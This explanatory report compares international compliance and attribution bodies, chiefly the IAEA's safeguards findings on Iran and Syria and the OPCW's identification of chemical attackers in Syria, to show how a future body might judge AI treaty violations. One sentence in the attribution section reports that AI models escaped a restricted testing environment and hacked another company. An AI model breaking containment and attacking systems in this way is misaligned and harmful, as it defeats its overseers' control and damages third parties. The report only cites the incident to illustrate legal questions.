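# What international compliance and attribution bodies suggest about judging AI violations

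## The steps of judging a treaty violation, and the AI bodies now proposed

International compliance bodies are the organisations, committees and courts that decide whether a state (or sometimes a company or an athlete) has kept to an international agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigates alleged chemical attacks. Others deal with trade, civil aviation, the ozone layer and doping in sport. Some have worked for decades and have made findings that held up and findings that governments ignored or blocked.

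Political leaders and researchers now propose a body of this kind for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. It would have to judge technical evidence, often against an accused party that denies the accusation. No such body exists yet, so the record of the older ones is the best guide to how it might work or fail.

### Four steps

Judging a treaty violation involves four steps. Fact-finding establishes what happened, and attribution links the act to whoever is responsible for it. A non-compliance finding is a formal decision that the act broke an obligation. The last step is the consequences, such as sanctions, compensation or the loss of voting rights. In international practice, different bodies often handle different steps, although people run them together in ordinary speech. "The inspectors caught them cheating", for example, covers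 the first three.

In an invented case, a treaty forbids any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a certain size unless the host state declares it in advance. Inspectors from the treaty's secretariat visit a data centre in a country called Arland. From power records and chip logs, they conclude that an undeclared run above the limit took place there in March. Their mandate covers only facts, so they stop there. A separate panel of investigators traces the run to a company. The conference of member states then finds, by vote, that Arland has broken the treaty. The conference cannot punish anyone, so it refers the case to the UN Security Council, where one permanent member vetoes sanctions. A few governments decide on their own to stop selling chips to Arland.

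The case could have failed at any of the handovers. Arland could have refused the inspectors entry, or the panel's investigation could have stalled at a shell company. The conference could have rejected the finding even if everyone present believed the inspectors. The division of labour also varies considerably. A court may establish the facts, attribute the act and rule on the breach in a single judgment, and governments sometimes impose penalties before anyone has finished establishing the facts.

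### What "attribution" covers

Attribution causes the most confusion of the four, because people use the word for three different questions:

- Which system or device did it?
- Which people or organisation ran that system?
- Does a state answer for them?

In Arland, engineers would have to show that the run took place on the chips in one hall and not on those next door, which a weather service rents. Investigators would use contracts, payment records and witnesses to find the company behind the run. Lawyers would have to determine whether Arland's government is responsible for the company's actions, since chip data can't settle that question.

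Answering one of these questions does not answer the others or establish a breach. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system and its developer were both known, but it was unclear whether the EU could enforce its AI Act over the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Whether the United States is responsible for what a private American company's models do is a separate question.

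### When a state answers for an act

The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on many of them as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed anything. They set out when an act counts as the state's own and require a state that commits a breach to stop it and make full reparation, but they do not list which acts are forbidden.

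A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include ministries, armed forces, intelligence services and local councils. It is also responsible for the acts of a private firm when the firm uses governmental powers the law has given it, such as when a contractor guards prisoners. In both cases, the state is responsible even if the official or firm exceeds its authority or disobeys orders.

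A state is responsible for the conduct of other private people and companies if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers have argued for forty years about how much control is enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, considered whether the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contra rebels in Nicaragua committed violations. It held that paying, arming and training the rebels fell short of that. In 1999 judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control" of an organised armed group, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to adopt it for state responsibility. Owning a company does not amount to control either. On the Commission's reading, the state must have used its ownership to bring about the conduct, which matters for any country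 with state-owned AI laboratories.

A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. Approval alone is not enough. The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. In its 1980 judgment, the ICJ did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it held that they were acting for the state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the occupation and the authorities had kept it going.

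Even where none of this applies, a state may have failed in its own duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent private people from doing harm, which lawyers call due diligence. The Court held Iran responsible for the first day in Tehran too, because Iran had done nothing to protect the embassy. Whether a state has broken this duty depends on what the government knew or should have known, and what it had the means to do, so harm alone does not prove a breach.

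In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ reached different conclusions at different steps. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. It did not find that those forces were organs of Serbia, or that Serbia had directed or controlled the killing, so it did not attribute the genocide to Serbia. But it held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, since Serbia had influence over the forces and reason to know of the danger, and did nothing. The Court awarded no compensation for this failure because nobody had shown that Serbian action would have stopped the massacre. It treated its declaration of the breach as sufficient redress.

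*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a view among some lawyers that existing norms, including those on state responsibility, already cover AI and that states should simply recognise this. That view is partly right. A court could use the 2001 articles to decide whose act a training run was, but the articles contain no rule on how large a training run may be.

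Private companies build many of the leading models, so an AI case would probably depend more often on the duty to prevent than on state control. Such cases are slow and uncertain because the accuser has to show what a government knew and what it could have done. Treaty drafters can avoid this problem. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, so nobody has to prove that the government controlled the launch company. With a similar clause in the invented treaty, Arland would answer for the company's run once investigators had established that it was a national activity of Arland.

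### How sure a body must be

A standard of proof is how certain a body must be before it states a finding. Four standards are common in international cases, and the table lists them from least to most strict.

| Standard | What the body must conclude | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Reliable and consistent information would lead a sensible, cautious person to believe that it happened | Most UN commissions of inquiry; OPCW investigations into who used chemical weapons |
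| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | Civil courts in England and many other countries |
| Comfortable satisfaction | It is clearly more than just likelier than not, though some reasonable doubt may remain; graver charges call for stronger evidence | Anti-doping cases |
| "Fully conclusive" evidence | The evidence leaves no serious room for another explanation | The ICJ, for charges of exceptional gravity such as genocide |

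Only the balance of probabilities can be stated as a number, which is a probability above 50 per cent. The ICJ has put no figure on "fully conclusive", but many lawyers read it as close to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The standard of proof can decide a case. Suppose the evidence against the company in Arland is an unusual pattern of power use and a former employee's account. The company replies that its chips were busy with drug research, which the treaty does not restrict. An inquiry that needs only reasonable grounds could well name the company. A panel that needs comfortable satisfaction would want support for the employee's account, such as logs or a second witness. A court that requires fully conclusive evidence would probably dismiss the claim.

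All three could be doing their jobs properly. A low standard of proof is defensible when a finding leads only to further investigation, but much less so when it leads straight to sanctions. Governments make a mistake when they treat a finding on reasonable grounds as a conviction, or dismiss it because it isn't one. A body may also be nearly certain that a run took place but have only reasonable grounds to say who was behind it, so its report should state the standard for each finding separately.

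### Who is asking for an AI body

People have proposed international AI institutions for years. A review by the Institute for Law & AI groups 49 proposals into seven models, ranging from scientific panels to schemes for sharing the benefits of AI. The model for enforcing standards or restrictions comes closest to judging violations. Governments made two moves of their own in 2026, but neither has so far produced a body with the power to judge a violation.

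One is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published in September by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They are more cautious about institutions, asking UN members only to "explore creating" a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Verification would be a form of fact-finding, and a meeting of states might develop into a place to vote on breaches, but the statement contains nothing on attribution or penalties.

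The Finnish list of 21 September had leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21, and more can still join the statement. The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. However, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20.

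The American absence looks the hardest to reverse. The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", as Uuk notes. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement anyway. Without the United States and China, an inspectorate would have no right of entry in the two countries that lead in building these systems.

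China's project is further along legally. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the founders. Another eight states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September statement.

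WAICO will have members, a budget and a decision-making council, but its purpose is cooperation. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO's functions include matching supply and demand for AI among members, helping countries build capacity, aligning technical standards and governance rules, and encouraging open-source development, all within the civilian domain. Its two organs are a Council and a Secretariat. Magliveras describes no inspectorate, court or compliance committee, and no limit on AI development that a member could break.

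The Council could set up further bodies later, and its voting rules would not be the main obstacle. It seeks consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, so one objector cannot block a decision. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if only those 20 attended and all voted, 14 votes would carry a motion. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is just short of two thirds. However, the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and any member can leave on a year's notice, so a government that expects an adverse finding can easily withdraw.

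Some scholars want WAICO to become a compliance body. Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, argued for this in *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published in Völkerrechtsblog a week after the signing. Huang wants a treaty-based organisation that harmonises safety standards and monitors compliance, with states adding obligations through later protocols as they agree on them. The agreement that Magliveras describes is far from this. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), saw WAICO mostly as a container for AI activities that China already runs with partner countries, and noted that little was known about how it would function.

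A smaller group has since gone further on evaluation while leaving judgment to national governments. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The safety standards are to be those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which are also to oversee compliance. Researchers have drafted AI treaties with their own decision procedures, but these are private texts and bind no state.

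## How IAEA inspections lead to a finding of non-compliance

Advocates of an international AI inspectorate often say they want "an IAEA for AI". The IAEA is an agency in Vienna, founded in 1957, whose inspectors check what governments tell it about their nuclear material. Diplomats call these checks safeguards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must each sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

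A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The government is therefore responsible for the material whether a ministry, a university or a private firm holds it. This works much like the responsibility clause in the Outer Space Treaty, and it means the Agency avoids most arguments about attribution. The Agency's difficulties are in establishing the facts and in how governments respond to them.

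### What inspectors check

Safeguards begin with a declaration, the state's own statement of its nuclear material and of the facilities that hold it. Plant operators then keep books on the material, much as a bank does on cash. At least once a year, the operator measures everything in the plant and works out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

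With perfect measurements and no theft, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero. It rarely is, because measurements contain errors and plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes. Inspectors compare the facility's records with the state's declaration, then weigh and measure a random sample of items to check the operator's figures.

Inspectors can't be at every plant all the time, so they leave seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record movements in the storage halls. The Agency calls an unbroken record from these devices "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, inspectors have to find the stock and measure it all again.

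Environmental swabs can detect activities missing from the accounting records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle shows whether the uranium was enriched, and roughly to what level. Inspectors take several samples at each spot so that more than one laboratory can test them and the Agency can keep some in reserve.

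Swabs can pick up tiny traces of nuclear material, but inspectors can't tell who made a particle from the particle alone. In 2003 they found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment site. Iran said the traces came from imported second-hand centrifuge parts. The Agency later compared them with samples from Pakistan, the source of the parts, and largely accepted the explanation.

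A declaration can be correct without being complete. It is correct if everything on it is where the state says it is, in the stated amount, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Accounting, seals and cameras mostly test correctness. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site.

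The Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors short-notice access to undeclared places and more information, for example about uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. If a state hasn't accepted the protocol, the Agency can still request a "special inspection". It has seldom done so, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

### How much plutonium could go missing

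Even correctness is hard to check at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, and measurement error is 1 per cent, the annual balance has an uncertainty (a standard deviation) of 80 kg. That is ten times what the Agency treats as a "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, which is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb.

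Suppose inspectors will accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve, they have to ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. Suppose they also want a 95 per cent chance of noticing a real loss. The loss then has to be another 1.65 standard deviations above the alarm line, so that measurement error hides it only one time in twenty. Adding the two gives the smallest loss they can reliably detect:

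3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

A state that took one significant quantity of nuclear material would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than a state that took none.

Calculating the balance every month lowers the detectable loss to 22 kg, because each balance covers a twelfth of the material with the same 1 per cent error. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a patient government could take less than that each month. The Agency therefore relies on cameras, seals and instruments in the pipework, which may reveal an unusual movement of material that the balance would miss.

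A shortfall doesn't prove theft either. In 2003 Japan said it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium from 25 years of work at its older plant in Tokai, and a few months later it revised the figure to 59 kg. The Agency did not accuse Japan of diverting any. These numbers would not carry over directly to accounting for AI compute, because people can count chips individually.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

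Inspectors report facts, but they cannot find a state in non-compliance. The Agency's Statute gives that decision to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, an analysis of the procedure, breaks Article XII.C of the Statute into steps, and Fisher (2023) summarises the penalties at the end. In outline:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, the Agency's head, through the deputy in charge of safeguards.
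2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and calls on the state to remedy it.
4. The Board reports the case to all members of the Agency, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the state still does not comply, the Board may suspend the Agency's assistance and the state's rights as a member.

The penalties in the last step are mild, and losing technical assistance would matter little to a state that wants a bomb. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

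The Board prefers to act by consensus, but it can make a finding by a simple majority of the members voting, and abstentions don't count. The question is partly technical, but a finding can lead to sanctions or worse, and the governments that wrote the Statute kept the decision for themselves. The vote also shows how many governments on the Board support the inspectors, which matters if other countries later have to enforce the finding.

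No text defines how serious a failure must be to count as non-compliance. The drafters wrote Article XII.C in 1956, twelve years before the NPT, mainly for countries that would receive reactors and fuel through the Agency. The standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board report a state if the Agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The Board therefore doesn't need to prove that a weapon exists, or even that material is missing.

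The lack of a definition of non-compliance leaves a lot of room for politics. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea is not on the list, although it admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board called this a serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. Leniency was defensible, because the amounts were tiny and South Korea had come forward itself. But governments less friendly with the United States saw favouritism, and without a definition nobody could show that they were wrong.

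### The Iranian and Syrian cases

The Board has made two findings against Iran, twenty years apart, and one against Syria in between.

| | Iran, first finding | Syria | Iran, second finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the case | An exiled opposition group revealed secret sites in August 2002 | Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007 | Inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared places from 2019 |
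| Date of the finding | 24 September 2005 | 9 June 2011 | 12 June 2025 |
| Vote (for, against, abstaining) | 22, 1, 12 | 17, 6, 11 | 19, 3, 11 |
| Report to the Security Council | February 2006, after another vote | In the same resolution | Not in that resolution |
| UN sanctions | From December 2006 | None | Old sanctions returned in September 2025 by another route |

Critics of the Agency complain that its findings come years late, and the dates confirm this, but the reasons for the delay differ from case to case. In the first Iranian case, inspectors got the main facts quickly. They visited Natanz in February 2003, and by November the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had told the Board that Iran had hidden enrichment and plutonium work for many years.

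The Board could have made a finding then, but it held off because France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol. The Board made the finding in September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of the programme, and waited until February 2006 to report the case to the Security Council.

So the inspectors were not to blame for most of that delay, and the governments benefited from it because Iran let inspectors use the Protocol's wider rights for about two years. Iran withdrew those rights after the Board voted to report the case, which gives some support to a second criticism, that the Agency can lose access as a result of a finding.

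In Syria, the inspectors themselves lacked evidence. They visited Dair Alzour once, in June 2008, after the Syrians had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. They found particles of processed uranium, but Syria insisted that the old building had been military, with no nuclear purpose, and did not let them back. Hibbs (2011), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts that ElBaradei's successor, Amano, evaluated intelligence from the United States, then found public data that appeared to support it, and only then endorsed the American conclusion.

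In IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Board accepted the conclusion that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It found that Syria had broken its agreement by building a reactor without declaring it and by withholding the design. The Board did not find that Syria had intended to make a bomb, and a finding of non-compliance did not require it to.

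The same resolution recorded Amano's regret that the Agency was not told about the site in time and that force was used before inspectors could establish the facts. A state with evidence of cheating can easily undermine the case by acting on it alone. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that several Board members doubted the grounds for referring Syria to the UN. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and the Security Council imposed no measures.

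Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened Syria to inspectors. Samples from 2024 at three sites linked to the reactor had already pointed to hidden work. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that one site had many particles of processed uranium, some of a kind produced by converting ore concentrate to uranium oxide. In July 2026 the government told the Agency about newly discovered nuclear material, and inspectors visited the following month.

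*Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports the discovery of around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it reactor fuel. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said the reactor was almost complete when Israel destroyed it and was of a type that makes bomb material efficiently, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". On 9 September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*.

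This outcome supports arguments on both sides. The 2011 finding against Syria was right, though it rested on partial evidence and foreign intelligence. The Agency had also been right in 2003, when its inspectors doubted American claims that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. However, the 2011 finding did not lead to the discovery of 73 tonnes of uranium, which stayed hidden until the Syrian government fell.

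In *Syria*, the British representative, Farrey (2026), told the Board that it had been right to keep the case on its agenda for so long. That is a fair defence, since the open case gave the new government a definite issue to resolve. Farrey also asked for more information on where the material had come from. The United States has long said that North Korea helped build the reactor, but the Board's finding covered only Syria's responsibility, not a supplier's.

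The second Iranian case was the slowest. Much of the suspected work dated from before 2004, and the Agency had been asking about it since 2019. The Board told Iran to cooperate in five resolutions between 2020 and 2024. After the June 2022 resolution, which stopped well short of a finding of non-compliance, Iran removed 27 of the Agency's cameras. This suggests that the Board could not protect access merely by avoiding the word "non-compliance".

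France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the June 2025 finding. A year later, the IAEA (2026) described the breach as Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared material and activities. Nineteen members, just over half of the Board, voted in favour. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members could not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

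The Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna made the main argument for acting, which was that Iran had had plenty of time to answer and that the Board would weaken its own role if it let such a long refusal pass. Waiting does make it harder for the accused state to say that nobody gave it a chance to explain, but six years was a long time to wait, especially as Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was growing. Iran responded to the vote by announcing expanded enrichment.

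### Strikes, sanctions and inspections since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, and the inspectors left.

The Agency lost its access after the finding, but Iran's government mostly blames the bombing. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible for the break in monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet PressTV. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has said he gave the order to prepare the attack in November 2024, long before the vote. The finding may have made the attack easier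 to justify, but probably didn't cause it.

UN sanctions came back through a mechanism that Iran had accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. The deal lifted earlier Security Council sanctions, but any of its remaining parties could notify the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that motion would have brought the sanctions back, so the veto, which normally protects the accused state, could only have helped the accusers.

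France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the notice. Russia and China say the step was invalid. The return of sanctions was the strongest consequence of the case, and it came from a clause negotiators wrote ten years earlier, which did not legally require the Board's finding.

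Access recovered a little and then got worse. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had missed, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). The Board then passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran declared that the Cairo agreement was no longer in effect. This is better evidence than the June vote that pressure from the Board can reduce inspectors' access, though the bombed sites had been closed to them all along.

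The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Grossi said a new US–Iranian deal required Iran to admit inspectors, but Tehran insisted that key sites would stay off-limits until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). Inspectors have still not entered the bombed sites. Grossi told the Board in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit.

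Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions permit, but can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear facilities. It has also raised concerns about the confidentiality of the Agency's work, after Washington offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes both complaints. They are self-serving, but a state whose declared sites have been bombed has an obvious reason to worry about who learns where its material is now.

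The Agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kg. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity. It is therefore enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment, which matches Grossi's estimate. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not verified this stock since June 2025. They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant near Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the first strikes began.

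Inspectors regained access in Syria and settled the main questions after fifteen years, which defenders of the Agency can cite in its favor. But Syria's natural uranium was of little use for a bomb without a reactor suited to turning it into plutonium, and Israel had destroyed the one at Dair Alzour. Iran's uranium is far closer to weapons grade, and some of it may be in places that inspectors have never seen.

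## How the OPCW identifies who used chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which some draft AI treaties use as a model, has banned making, keeping or using chemical weapons since 1997. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while OPCW inspectors check the work. The system resembles nuclear safeguards, but attributing a chemical attack is much harder than attributing undeclared uranium, which usually belongs to the state where inspectors find it. In a civil war, several armed groups may have had the means to carry out the same attack.

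Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States and Russia had brokered a plan to remove its arsenal. Kimball (2026), in *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, reports that 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents were removed. Reports of new attacks, mostly with chlorine, began before the removal was complete.

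Chlorine is difficult to police because waterworks and factories use it every day, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans it only as a weapon. Finding a cylinder in a warehouse does not prove a violation, so investigators have to establish what someone did with the chlorine.

### Who answers which question

The OPCW divides a Syrian case between its staff and its member states:

- The Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, asks whether somebody used a toxic chemical as a weapon.
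- The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), at work since June 2019, asks who did it.
- The Executive Council of 41 states and the Conference of all members decide whether a state has broken the Convention, and with what consequences.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) can link a chemical attack to a military unit, a commander or a government, but it does not rule on legal responsibility and cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. It passes its files to a UN body that prepares criminal cases for national and international courts.

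Under this division, investigators do not vote on the verdict, but the process is slow. The IIT may investigate an attack only after the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical use was at least likely. After an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, the Mission reported in January 2022, and the IIT started work in March 2024 and published its report in January 2026.

### A veto in New York and a vote in The Hague

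The IIT's predecessor was the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. The Security Council unanimously created it in August 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two attacks with sulfur mustard, a blistering agent.

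Russia had voted for the Mechanism but turned against it after the findings against its Syrian ally. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the chlorine cases. On 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out, Russia vetoed an extension of the Mechanism. It blocked two more attempts in November, and the mandate ran out. Because the mandate needed renewal, Russia could end the Mechanism by refusing to extend it, without winning a vote to abolish it. One member later left the World Trade Organization's appeal court without judges in a similar way.

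Russia's complaints about method had some substance. The investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun because they considered it too dangerous, and they relied heavily on material that others had collected. But when Russia supported a rival draft that would have made the investigators redo the case, it won only four of the Council's fifteen votes.

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Such a decision needs two thirds of the members voting, in this case 71 of 106.

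Russia and Syria have argued that the decision was unlawful because the Convention gives the OPCW's staff technical tasks, and only the Security Council may name a guilty party. They say that giving the staff a new power would amend the treaty, and a single vote against defeats an amendment. If they are right, Russia could have blocked the IIT in The Hague too.

Supporters reply that the Convention requires the Conference to oversee the treaty's implementation, promote its purpose and review compliance. They argue that the Conference can hardly review compliance with a ban on use without knowing who used the weapons. The treaty's annex on alleged use also requires inspectors to report anything that might help identify a weapon's origin, and the 2018 decision repeats much of that wording.

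The supporters' reading of the text is stronger, particularly because the IIT leaves the legal finding to the member states. It isn't conclusive, though, since naming a squadron goes well beyond reporting an impurity in a sample, and no court has ruled on the point. Opponents also fought the team's funding in November 2018, but the Conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. Syria refused to let the team into the country.

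The IIT has published five reports since then.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Whom the team named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
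| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

### The cylinder at Kafr Zeita

In 2016, rebels held Kafr Zeita, about 30 km north of the city of Hama. On the evening of 1 October, a yellow gas cylinder hit the top of a cave system there, about 300 metres from a hospital. Nobody died, but the OPCW (2026) counts 62 people with symptoms, 35 of whom received hospital treatment.

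The IIT reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and consulted nine outside experts. It never inspected the site, because Assad's government kept the team out of Syria and, after his fall, security problems prevented a visit to the town. By then the team expected to learn little from the damaged ground.

Syria's former government had denied using chemical weapons anywhere and suggested that its enemies staged such incidents. The team therefore tested four scenarios:

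- Somebody released a chemical at the site by other means and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. The victims' symptoms would be real.
- Nobody released any chemical. Somebody planted an empty commercial cylinder, and actors pretended to be ill for the cameras.
- An aircraft dropped the chemical weapon.
- Somebody fired or released it from the ground.

The cylinder was the main physical evidence, but the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission did not receive it until 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack. To account for those months, investigators authenticated photographs and videos from the morning of 2 October 2016, and a munitions specialist matched the cylinder in them to the one in storage. This is good evidence that it was the same cylinder, but photographs can't rule out every kind of tampering in between.

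From April 2017, the chain of custody was much tighter. Staff sealed the samples and recorded each transfer. They sent samples for outside analysis to designated laboratories, which must pass regular OPCW tests. They included control samples, some with the substance being tested for and some without it, to detect false results. The laboratories checked every seal against the custody form on arrival.

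#### What the chemistry could exclude

In October 2024 the team took twelve samples from the cylinder: six of rust, four of paint and two from the stump of its brass valve. The rust inside was rich in chloride, which chlorine leaves behind when it reacts with metal. On the outside, the rust at the neck had about seven times as much chloride as the rust on the body, as expected if gas had rushed out of a broken top.

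The paint showed a similar pattern. A fatty acid that forms when reactive chlorine reacts with this type of paint was 21 times as concentrated near the neck as on the body. Rust on the ring at the base fits the pattern less well, because it had more chloride than rust on the body. The investigators attribute this to the cylinder tumbling down a slope while leaking, which would have blurred the pattern lower down.

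Bleach also contains reactive chlorine and could have produced the marker in the paint, so the brass valve was important evidence. A photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack shows that the valve's broken surface was red-brown. Chlorine gas strips zinc out of yellow brass and leaves a layer of copper. A forensic laboratory found that the surface of the valve stump was about 95 per cent copper, compared with 62 per cent for the metal underneath.

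The laboratory then exposed fresh brass to the likely alternatives. Chlorine gas turned it red-brown within half an hour. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly in a day.

These results are strong evidence against the theory that conspirators staged the scene with an empty commercial cylinder. The conspirators would have had to apply several chemicals in the right places and concentrations, and to rupture the steel without explosives, since the Mission had found no trace of any. The team judged this highly unlikely.

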